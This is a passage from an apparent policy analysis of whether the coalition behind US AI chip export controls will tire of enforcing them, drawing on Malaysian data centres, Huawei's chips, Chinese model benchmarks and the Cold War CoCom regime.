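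Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that Brazil's government also started by assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warns that the rule could affect a federal supercomputer and private data centres that the government has been encouraging. American officials did not explain why Brazil was on the list. The Brazilian Report, in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), suspects that the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a data centre.

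None of the five openly refused to comply. But three weeks is too short to detect fatigue, and a government loses little by promising to comply until it has to turn away customers.

### Are the hosts more likely to defect or more dependent?

Argentina could break the 1980 grain embargo because it grew its own grain, but Malaysia has no chips of its own to replace Nvidia's. If it loses access to American technology, it also loses most of the computing power it can rent to China.

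A simple model shows when that dependence is enough to keep a host in line. Suppose that Chinese customers bring in a share k of the value of its data centres, and that it can replace a share r of them with other customers. If it tolerates evasion, it keeps all its customers but runs a risk q that Washington will cut off its chips. Other chips, such as Huawei's, could then sustain a share h of the industry. Compliance is worthwhile if

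q × (1 − h) > k × (1 − r)

Estimates of k vary widely. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of data centre capacity in South-east Asia at 32 to 63 percent. The table uses both ends of that range to calculate the lowest cut-off risk that would deter a host. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Assumptions | k = 32% | k = 63% |
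|---|---|---|
| No replacement customers and no alternative chips | 32% | 63% |
| Other customers replace half of the Chinese business | 16% | 32% |
| The same, and alternative chips sustain 40% of the industry | 27% | 53% |

As in the repeated game, the industry's total value does not affect whether a host complies, because it raises the host's gain from breaking the controls and its possible loss in proportion. For now, hosts have reason to comply because demand from other customers is strong and alternatives to Nvidia are weak. Better Huawei chips would weaken the incentive to comply even if AI's value stayed the same.

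Investors reacted before the rule existed. On 13 November, amid the Megaspeed investigation, Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) cited bankers who said that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. A former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". Lenders evidently do not think other customers have replaced the Chinese ones yet. A host can also lose its supply of chips even if its own government has done nothing wrong. In early December, Nvidia told server makers to halt shipments while it adapted to the new rules, according to Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026).

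Washington has leverage over Malaysia beyond chips. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, and American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 38 billion from China. Import restrictions could therefore hurt Malaysia even if its data centres found other suppliers. The exemption for American companies makes Washington's threat easier to carry out, because it can punish local operators without hurting Google or Microsoft, but Malaysia would also lose less because it would keep its American data centres.

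Dependence makes open defection unlikely, but it gives hosts a weaker reason to enforce the rules vigorously, because a government that quietly neglects inspections keeps its Chinese customers until someone notices. Hosts also have less reason than the United States to fear Chinese AI, so their compliance depends mostly on the threat of punishment. If Washington changes course again, as it did over the H200, they will have little reason of their own to keep complying.

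ASML and the Dutch government are in a stronger position. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which American chip companies need as much as anyone. But the machines contain American parts, including light sources from ASML's own factory in California, so neither side can easily do without the other. More demand for AI chips gives the Dutch government more bargaining power in Washington and ASML more customers outside China. The government would probably use that power to seek exceptions, as it did over maintenance, before it considered abandoning the controls.

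### Who would police the hosts?

The Bureau of Industry and Security is a small agency that has to enforce export controls worldwide. Its budget was $191 million in 2024, and it carried out about 1,500 checks on buyers abroad in 2023, covering every kind of controlled product. For years it had a single export control officer for South-east Asia and Australasia. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 data centre projects twice a year would take 234 checks, nearly a sixth of the 2023 total.

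The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency for 2027. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think even this would leave it short of resources, and they criticise its outdated technology. They recommend giving much of the work to exporters and independent auditors.

Inspectors who reach a data centre can still be fooled. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers filled a site with dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. The dummies had manufacturer labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the company being inspected name its representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check their credentials on arrival. They also suggest that inspectors test whether the equipment works.

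A cheaper method is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a trusted server nearby. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's response within 10 milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. This could detect smuggling without a visit, but it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

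Location checks can't detect remote access, because the chip is where it should be. To find the real customer, an auditor has to see who is renting the computing power and who owns that company. The November rule requires operators to investigate their customers' ownership, including indirect Chinese control. Avellar and Grunewald also propose auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate these audits as only moderately effective and relatively intrusive, and nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

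American investigators also have limited powers abroad. They can blacklist or fine a Malaysian company, but they may need Malaysia's help to inspect the company's records and premises. The United States therefore relies on host countries to help expose violations that benefit their own economies. More money for the agency would raise the risk of detection, q, but a reluctant host could still lower it by delaying visits or withholding records.

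## Whether controls that seem not to work lose support

Governments that enforce the chip controls can see what they give up, such as Nvidia's lost sales in China or Malaysia's stalled data centre projects, but nobody can measure what AI China would have built with more chips. If these governments take losses every year and China still releases better models, they may conclude that enforcement achieves nothing.

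When controls seem not to work, governments expect to lose less if the coalition collapses. This loss is L in the earlier inequality, G < p × L. A government that thinks the controls have no effect expects to lose nothing when they end, so even a small gain is enough reason to leave. It may think this even if it fears Chinese AI as much as before.

### Why slowing can look like failing

A control fails outright if the target gets as far as it would have without it. Outsiders will struggle to distinguish this from a control that slows the target without stopping it. Suppose China's AI capability, on some measure, would double every 12 months without controls and doubles every 15 months with them. After four years, it would have grown sixteenfold without controls and about ninefold with them. China would have over 40 percent less capability than it could have had, but members would see only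 the ninefold growth.

An impressive Chinese model should therefore change a careful observer's mind only slightly. Suppose an official is 70 percent confident that the controls slow China, and thinks a model this good was 80 percent likely if they do and 95 percent likely if they don't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, the official's confidence should fall to 66 percent. Five such models would lower it to about 50 percent, if each counted as independent evidence. Even people who reason well can slowly come to doubt the controls, and people who compare China's progress with no progress at all will give up on them much sooner.

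The American controls also lack a clear test of success. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Supporters can therefore call a result a success because some lead remains, while critics call the same result a failure because China has advanced.

### China's own chips

Huawei executive Eric Xu said that by autumn 2026 the company was selling more AI chips in China than Nvidia. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, gives a projection that Huawei will have roughly 60 percent of the market by the end of the year. These shares are poor evidence of quality, because decisions by the US and Chinese governments pushed Nvidia out and left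 Chinese buyers with few other suppliers.

Hart's estimates of quality are rough, but they show that Huawei's gap with Nvidia depends heavily on which chips are compared. Huawei's Ascend 910C runs trained language models at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. It reaches only about a seventh of the peak speed of Nvidia's B300, from 2025, in the low-precision arithmetic that newer chips use to run models faster. Huawei expects each chip in its next family, the Ascend 960, to be about twice as good as its predecessor. It has brought the release of the training version forward by nine months, to early 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026).

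Quantity may be the tighter limit. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that its supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. A year earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. At Hart's ratio, those would do the work of 360,000 to 420,000 H100s. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong that November were each at least as fast as an H100, so they held more computing power than Huawei's main chip would supply in a year. (Huawei also makes other AI chips, and its actual output may have differed from the plan.)

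Smaller Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly from a low base. Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000 percent in the first half of 2026, to $183.9 million, an amount Nvidia took in every three and a half hours during its latest quarter.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure China's lag by how long ago American models reached the level of the best Chinese one. The result depends heavily on which tests they use. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 in five fields, including mathematics and cyber security. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), uses two general indexes to assess Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber skills to assess GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu.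 All three models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's own tests | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | About 8 |
| Tests that DeepSeek published | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | About 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
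| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The eight-month estimate is more credible than the two-month one because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. The Artificial Analysis index heavily weights short coding jobs and everyday office tasks, where Chinese models do well. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

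The gap looks smaller when measured by test scores. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in spring 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily, a state newspaper, gave around 3 percent in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such figures can mislead when scores are near the maximum. If an American model answers 97 percent of questions correctly and a Chinese one 94 percent, the gap is about 3 percent, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes.

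The reaction to Kimi K3 shows how quickly a country slowed by controls can appear to have caught up. The day after the model's launch in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one text ranking while costing 40 percent less. Six days later, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. By December, Kimi K3's successor trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

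Security officials have more reason to worry about cyber skills than about office tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report from November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China went further, concluding that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cyber security. Their evidence was that in September Zhipu's newest model had matched the cyber skills of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But five months is not much less than six, and Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since late February, which puts the lag at six or seven months.

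Copying accounts for some of China's progress. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which takes far less computing power than reaching the same level independently. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, though analysts also credit greater efficiency. Chinese models can therefore be close to American ones even if China is severely short of chips.

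### American companies that use Chinese models

The controls can look especially futile when American companies choose Chinese AI. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an account of the chairmen's report. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the flagship model of its Cursor coding platform on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees as calling the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so these cases cannot show how common the practice is.

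The chairmen attribute the adoption of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. But a company that summarises support calls doesn't need the world's best model, so its choice is weak evidence that China has caught up. DoorDash said it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although replacing one would take six months.

These companies could also push against the controls, because slower progress at Alibaba or Moonshot would leave them with worse free models. But they have much less at stake than Nvidia. They can keep using the models they have already downloaded, and Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer.

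The chairmen responded to China's progress with 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Apparent failure of the controls can lead to stricter rules as well as to fatigue, and the outcome probably depends on how people explain China's progress. Those who blame smuggling or distillation will want to close the loopholes, while those who credit Huawei's engineers will see less point in continuing the controls.

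### Why China turned down Nvidia's chips

China began to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip within weeks of the US decision to allow them again. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over whether the chip contained a "back door", which Nvidia denied. American proposals to build location tracking into exported chips had given the regulator grounds for suspicion. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Reuters reported in November that state-funded data centres could no longer use foreign AI chips, and in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep out the H200. China later let in limited numbers.

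Beijing's import restrictions make sense for a government that wants its own chip industry. Each developer prefers Nvidia because its existing software runs on Nvidia's chips, but Huawei's software will improve only if many developers use it. The restrictions guarantee Huawei those users. After Washington's reversals on the H20, any Chinese company that relied on the chip also risked another sudden ban.

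When the target of export controls declines to buy, there is less to gain from defecting from them. By November 2026, only about 7 percent of the H200 chips that Washington had approved by May had legally entered mainland China. By contrast, Iraq and Russia needed oil revenue while under sanctions, so they offered buyers discounts and favours. Iraq did halt its oil exports in 2001 in protest at plans to revise the sanctions, but only for about a month.

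China's refusal lowers G, but it also strengthens the claim that China no longer needs American chips. Members who believe this will think they have less to lose by ending the controls. Beijing can also reopen its market at any time, so G could quickly rise again.

### Who still wanted them

China's private internet companies still wanted the chips their government discouraged them from buying. Reuters reported in December 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba had asked Nvidia about buying the H200. At the end of the month, it reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for 2026. These companies compete with one another, and each bears the full burden of switching to Huawei, while the benefit of a stronger national chip industry goes mostly to others.

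Chinese regulators wanted domestic chips, and state-funded data centres had to use them. But Reuters examined Chinese tender documents in January 2024 and found that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of US-banned Nvidia chips over the previous year. China's self-sufficiency campaign therefore also has an enforcement problem, since each company or laboratory gains by buying Nvidia's chips while the others build up Huawei.

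### Do the controls defeat their own purpose?

Critics argue that the controls defeat their own purpose by speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency. Huawei's growing sales and accelerated schedule support this argument. But China had set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later, so the controls cannot have started the effort. The controls added urgency and a large group of customers who could no longer rely on Nvidia.

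Supporters of the controls answer that China would have advanced faster without them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Huawei also relied partly on foreign suppliers. In 2025 TechInsights, which takes chips apart, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Ahmed (November 2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the controls.

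Both sides could be right, but at different times. Suppose China would buy 100 units of foreign computing power a year without controls and 20 with them. Its own factories start at 10 units a year, and their output grows by 20 percent a year without controls and 60 percent with them. The controls then reduce China's annual supply for about five years and increase it afterwards. But if its foreign purchases would have grown by 30 percent a year without controls, as they might in a boom, the controls reduce its supply for more than 11 years. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that controls can reduce China's supply for long enough to be valuable even if they eventually backfire.

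Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two readings.

| Evidence | If the controls are backfiring | If they are slowing China |
|---|---|---|
| Black-market price of Nvidia servers in China | Falls towards the American price | Stays far above it |
| Chips that developers choose when free to buy either | Mostly Huawei's | Mostly Nvidia's |
| Huawei's output after its foreign parts run out | Keeps rising | Levels off |
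| China's lag on private tests | Shrinks | Holds steady or grows |

So far the evidence favours the supporters. The markup on smuggled B300 servers was still very high in November 2026, and the orders for H200s suggest that developers with a free choice would buy from Nvidia, but Beijing's restrictions prevent a proper test of this. Nobody yet knows how Huawei will manage without foreign parts. The lag on private tests has also narrowed in cyber security. The critics' main prediction concerns the 2030s, so four years of evidence cannot refute it.

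### When success is invisible

A denial coalition can at least watch its target's chips and models to judge whether its controls are working. When a restraint agreement works, its members see only that nobody releases a more capable model and no disaster follows. They may begin to doubt that the danger was real as they keep paying for inspectors and giving up the profits of better AI.

Years without accidents are no evidence that the controls were unnecessary. If nobody builds the restricted systems, they cause no accidents, whether the danger was grave or imaginary. By Bayes' rule, an outcome that is equally likely either way should not change anyone's beliefs about the danger. But people often reason differently. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing their computers for the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the threat had been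 exaggerated.

These doubts would grow while the response window shrank and adequate monitoring became more expensive. Members would need evidence of danger before any disaster, such as tests on existing models or attempted violations that inspectors had caught. An agreement with one foiled violation might keep its support longer than one with no known violations, because members would know that somebody had thought the forbidden system worth building and that inspectors could catch the attempt.

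## Whether fear of a rival's AI holds a coalition together

A government that doubts whether its controls work may still keep them if it fears the target country enough. This is the main reason to expect enforcement fatigue to come more slowly with AI than with oil. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq threatened its neighbours but posed little danger to France, Russia or China, which lost trade by enforcing the embargo. A rival with much better AI could threaten every coalition member through cyberattacks or new weapons, and the threat could grow each year as the technology improved.

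In the inequality G < p × L, fear affects L, the loss a member expects if the coalition collapses. L has two parts:

L = T × e

T is the harm the member expects from the rival's AI if nobody restricts it, and e is the share of that harm that the coalition prevents. A member that fears the rival's AI has a high T, but e may shrink as the rival learns to make its own chips. If T doubled from 100 to 200 while e fell from 20 to 8 percent, their product, L, would drop from 20 to 16, and members would have less reason to enforce the controls even though they were twice as afraid.

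The best historical test is CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members faced a common nuclear-armed enemy, and the committee lasted more than three times as long as the embargo on Iraq.

### How CoCom worked

The United States and six West European countries founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its eventual 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), part of a study for the US Congress, describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that the members probably never wrote down. No member had a legal duty to obey the committee's decisions. West German officials thought making CoCom official would destroy it, because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

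CoCom kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Most disputes concerned the industrial list. Changing a list required the consent of every member, and so did an exception, which allowed a single sale of a listed item:

1. A company asked its own government for permission to sell.
2. The government sent the request to CoCom's headquarters in Paris.
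3. The other governments reviewed it and recommended approval or refusal.
4. CoCom approved the sale only if nobody objected.

Any member could therefore block an exception, whereas an American president can make exceptions to the chip controls unilaterally. But members rarely used this power. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, about an elevenfold increase after adjusting for inflation.

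The United States had a reputation as the strictest member, yet by the 1970s it was making about half of the requests for exceptions, mostly because American companies led the world in computers. It needed its allies' consent for those sales, so it had a reason to approve their requests. A veto does little to prevent fatigue when every member wants exceptions.

CoCom's loosest decade also casts doubt on the idea that fear grows with a rival's capabilities. The Soviet nuclear stockpile overtook the American one in the 1970s, but relations between the two countries had improved, and exceptions to CoCom's export controls multiplied. Allied governments seem to have responded more to crises and diplomacy than to the size of the Soviet arsenal. Steady progress in Chinese AI might likewise frighten them less than a single attack would.

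### The break over China in 1957

During the Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought American and allied forces, CoCom's members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, a gap officials called the "China differential". After the fighting stopped in 1953, allied support for the differential faded, according to Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*.

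Washington had blocked every attempt to revise the embargo rules, but exceptions were already weakening them. Members sought exceptions to ship $3 million of embargoed goods to China in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956, according to *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)* (1957).

In April 1957 the British ambassador, Caccia, warned American officials that more than 100 members of Parliament from both sides of the House had backed a motion against the China embargo. The motion endorsed an appeal from the Federation of British Industries (*Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary*). Later that month Washington offered to ease the controls on China if its allies tightened those on the Soviet bloc in Europe, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*.

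The two sides could not agree. On 30 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would apply the same lists to China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). He expected most other members to follow, and the differential ended that year. President Eisenhower said a few days later that he saw little advantage in the United States keeping the differential, according to an editor's note to Macmillan's *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, but the American embargo on China lasted until 1971.

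CoCom's unanimity rule had given the United States a veto over any formal loosening of the controls. But CoCom could not compel members to obey, so Britain got around the veto by announcing what it would do. The rule protected the controls only while members were willing to accept a single member's veto.

Fear explains much of this episode. In 1956 American intelligence found "a growing belief among the allies" that tensions would ease. South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines, which felt more threatened by communist forces in Asia, wanted to keep the differential. Japan was also close to China but opposed the differential, because Japanese industry had long depended on Chinese raw materials. A threatened country may still put trade first if it depends on that trade enough.

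Britain stayed in CoCom and kept its controls on the goods that the committee also withheld from the Soviet Union. The coalition gave up the controls that its members were no longer fearful enough to support, and the rest lasted another 37 years.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline of about 3,000 miles to bring natural gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to equipment that Western firms made under American licences (Congressional Research Service, *Soviet Pipeline*, 1982), so a British factory could break American law by fulfilling a contract that was legal in Britain.

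European governments told their companies to ignore Reagan's embargo. France ordered its firms to defy it, and Britain forbade the companies concerned to comply, according to Hansard (1982). Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019) counts the dispute among the most serious between the United States and Europe over sanctions.

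Reagan gave way within five months, announcing the end of the sanctions in a message to allied leaders on 12 November, published as *Reagan letter to Thatcher* (1982). RFE/RL notes that the United States had by then increased its own grain sales to the Soviet Union. Europeans could fairly complain that Washington was protecting American farmers while European factories lost orders.

West Germany wanted Soviet gas even though Soviet troops were just across its border. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, argue that the allies supported a committee for withholding military technology but refused to let Washington use export controls to punish Soviet behaviour. The allies feared the Soviet Union (T was high in the formula), but they did not think this particular trade made it much more dangerous (e was close to zero).

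The same could happen with AI. An ally worried about Chinese cyberattacks might agree to withhold the newest chips but refuse to stop servicing older chipmaking machines, because it sees little connection between those machines and the attacks.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In 1987 American analysts found that much quieter propellers had made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had violated CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which went to a Leningrad shipyard that made propellers.

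Toshiba had at first refused to sell. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling similar machines. The French government defended those sales partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well". This is the contagion that Drezner describes, and it happened even though the buyer was a military threat to all three countries.

The Japanese courts treated the offence lightly. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) contrasts the company's fine of about $15,000 with Toshiba's annual revenue of $17 billion. Washington reacted far more harshly, though ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* attributes this partly to American anxiety about competition from Japanese technology companies.

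The scandal led to stricter enforcement. In January 1988 CoCom set up a working group to bring its members' licensing and policing up to a common standard. The members agreed in June 1990 to meet that standard in full by the following April, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). After nearly 40 years, a clear case of harm could still revive a tired coalition. The propellers made the danger more concrete than a general warning about Soviet technology could. If investigators traced a damaging cyberattack to an AI system that China had trained on smuggled chips, allied governments might respond similarly.

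### Why the members closed it

CoCom's members decided in November 1993 to close the committee, which ended on 31 March 1994. The Soviet Union had collapsed two years earlier, and Western governments now wanted Russia to build a market economy. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) adds that members worried about their exporters' competitiveness and thought the United States had too much control. The US government itself had come to believe that the embargo was making it harder for Russia to convert its arms factories to civilian production. This was a change of policy more than fatigue, because the purpose of the controls had largely disappeared.

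Cupitt and Grillot (1997), in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, compared six kinds of cooperation among COCOM members in 1985–89 and 1990–94 and found that all six increased after 1989. A simple theory of fear would predict that cooperation faded as the Soviet threat did. Cupitt and Grillot attribute the increase to the members' sense of belonging to a community of liberal states.

Cheaper compliance may also be part of the explanation. In 1990 the members agreed to replace the industrial list with a "core list". If this meant giving up fewer sales, cooperation could improve even as fear declined. The stricter enforcement that followed the Toshiba case would also have taken a few years to show results. Whatever the cause, the period was short, and it ended with the members closing CoCom.

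### Fear or American pressure?

American money mattered a great deal at the start. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. Under a wartime law, the Battle Act, Washington later threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. It never did so, and often used CoCom's exceptions to justify continuing the aid.

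The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that this economic leverage created CoCom and held it together in its early years. But the size of the embargo list followed the danger of war more closely than the amount of aid. Between November 1949 and November 1951, a period in which the Korean War began, the list grew from 86 items to 270, even though annual aid fell to $2.9 billion. In 1954, the year after the armistice, the members cut the list from 265 items to 170. Item counts are a crude measure, since one entry may cover far more trade than another. The Battle Act also gave the remaining aid more force, but the fall in aid cannot explain why the list tripled.

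By 1955 trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than American aid, and Washington soon lost most of its financial leverage, but CoCom survived. When American researchers interviewed officials in West Germany, France and Japan in the late 1970s, none questioned the need to withhold military technology, and they said their countries would withhold it even if CoCom did not exist. They were much less willing to restrict civilian goods that might have military uses, and one French spokesman said that "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter".

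CoCom also had uses unrelated to fear. It let Japan refuse awkward Chinese or Soviet requests by pointing to the list. German and French companies watched their foreign competitors for violations because they did not want to lose sales to companies that broke the rules. These habits could continue after aid ended and fear faded.

Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, argues that fear of Soviet expansion, taken to its logical conclusion, would have required ending all trade with Eastern Europe. West European governments stopped well short of that, probably because they also feared the political and economic consequences.

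Fear and pressure are hard to separate, because American pressure worked partly through fear. In 1962 the United States wanted its NATO allies to stop selling large steel pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline. It got West Germany to cancel contracts its companies had already signed, but could not stop Britain or Italy from selling. American protection gave the United States leverage only over allies that felt they needed it, and West Germany depended on it more than Britain or Italy did because it was more exposed to Soviet attack.

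Most likely, fear sustained CoCom's ban on military goods, and American pressure determined how far the controls extended to other goods. This is discouraging for chip controls, because an AI chip can run a weapons simulation or a shopping website, which places it among the dual-use goods on which CoCom's members agreed least.

### How much allies fear Chinese AI

Belfield argues that Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea take part in the chip controls because they share American concern about Chinese capabilities and value their partnership with Washington. This is plausible for Japan, but the coalition is less uniform than Belfield's account suggests. South Korea did not join the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023, and its companies mainly follow American rules.

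Governments see the threat from China differently. Japan has a territorial dispute with China, and its 2022 National Security Strategy called China's conduct Japan's "greatest strategic challenge". South Korea and Taiwan also have reason to fear China, but Lind and Mastanduno point out that both worry about provoking it or getting drawn into a war between China and the United States. Greater fear could therefore make them cautious about joining the controls.

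The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China. In its 2022 strategy, NATO described Russia as the most direct threat to its members and China as a challenge to their interests, security and values. Much of Europe's concern about China comes from its support for Russia's war in Ukraine. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit their chip technology exports only "under significant duress". Both sides knew that Washington could have used its power over foreign products containing American technology. Dutch ministers might describe their reasons differently from this American official, but the official's account is hard to reconcile with a coalition held together mainly by shared fear.

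These statements concern China in general, and the evidence about AI points to narrower worries. In early 2025 Australia, Taiwan and several South Korean ministries barred DeepSeek's chatbot from official devices, largely because they feared sensitive data could reach China. A government can ban a chatbot for that reason without believing Chinese AI threatens its survival. Britain has come closer to the American view, since its AI testers worked with their American counterparts to assess the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But Britain does not make the chips or machines that matter most to the coalition.

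The main suppliers' actions suggest that they fear Chinese AI less than Washington does and that they depend on the United States.

Allies also have more to lose now than CoCom's members did. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about 10 percent of those members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals that allied industries need. Gray adds that Washington has used up goodwill by threatening allies over matters such as Greenland, and that allies depend on the United States less than they did in the 1950s.

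The chip coalition has one important advantage over CoCom. European and Japanese officials used to argue that the Soviet Union would buy elsewhere if they refused to sell, so each country thought its own defection would make little difference, and p in the inequality was low. The Dutch government cannot argue this about extreme ultraviolet machines, because only ASML makes them. Its p is close to 1, so even a moderate fear of China could be enough to keep it in the coalition. For older machines p is lower, because China has other suppliers.

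A coalition may need to last for decades, and the rival its members fear can also change in that time. In the 1980s the United States came to see China as a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union. In 1985, 14 years after ending its own total embargo on China, it persuaded CoCom to relax the limits on exports there. According to Gray, 95 percent of the American licence applications that reached the committee that year concerned China.

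### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Some Americans who want to stay ahead of China draw the opposite conclusion from the same fear, arguing that the United States should sell China chips so that Chinese developers continue to rely on American technology. They say that developers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, whose chips will improve faster as a result. They think e in the formula is negative, meaning that controls make the danger worse, so the more they fear Chinese AI, the more they want to sell.

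CSIS warns of "designing out", in which foreign companies remove American technology from their products to escape American rules. Strict export rules earlier encouraged foreign satellite manufacturers to avoid American parts. American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, though other causes may have contributed.

Some Europeans made this argument about the Soviet Union in the 1970s. They held that selling it technology would make it dependent on the West, while an embargo would push it to become self-sufficient. The 1962 pipe embargo gave them some support, since it delayed the Soviet pipeline by only a year and led Moscow to expand its own pipe production.

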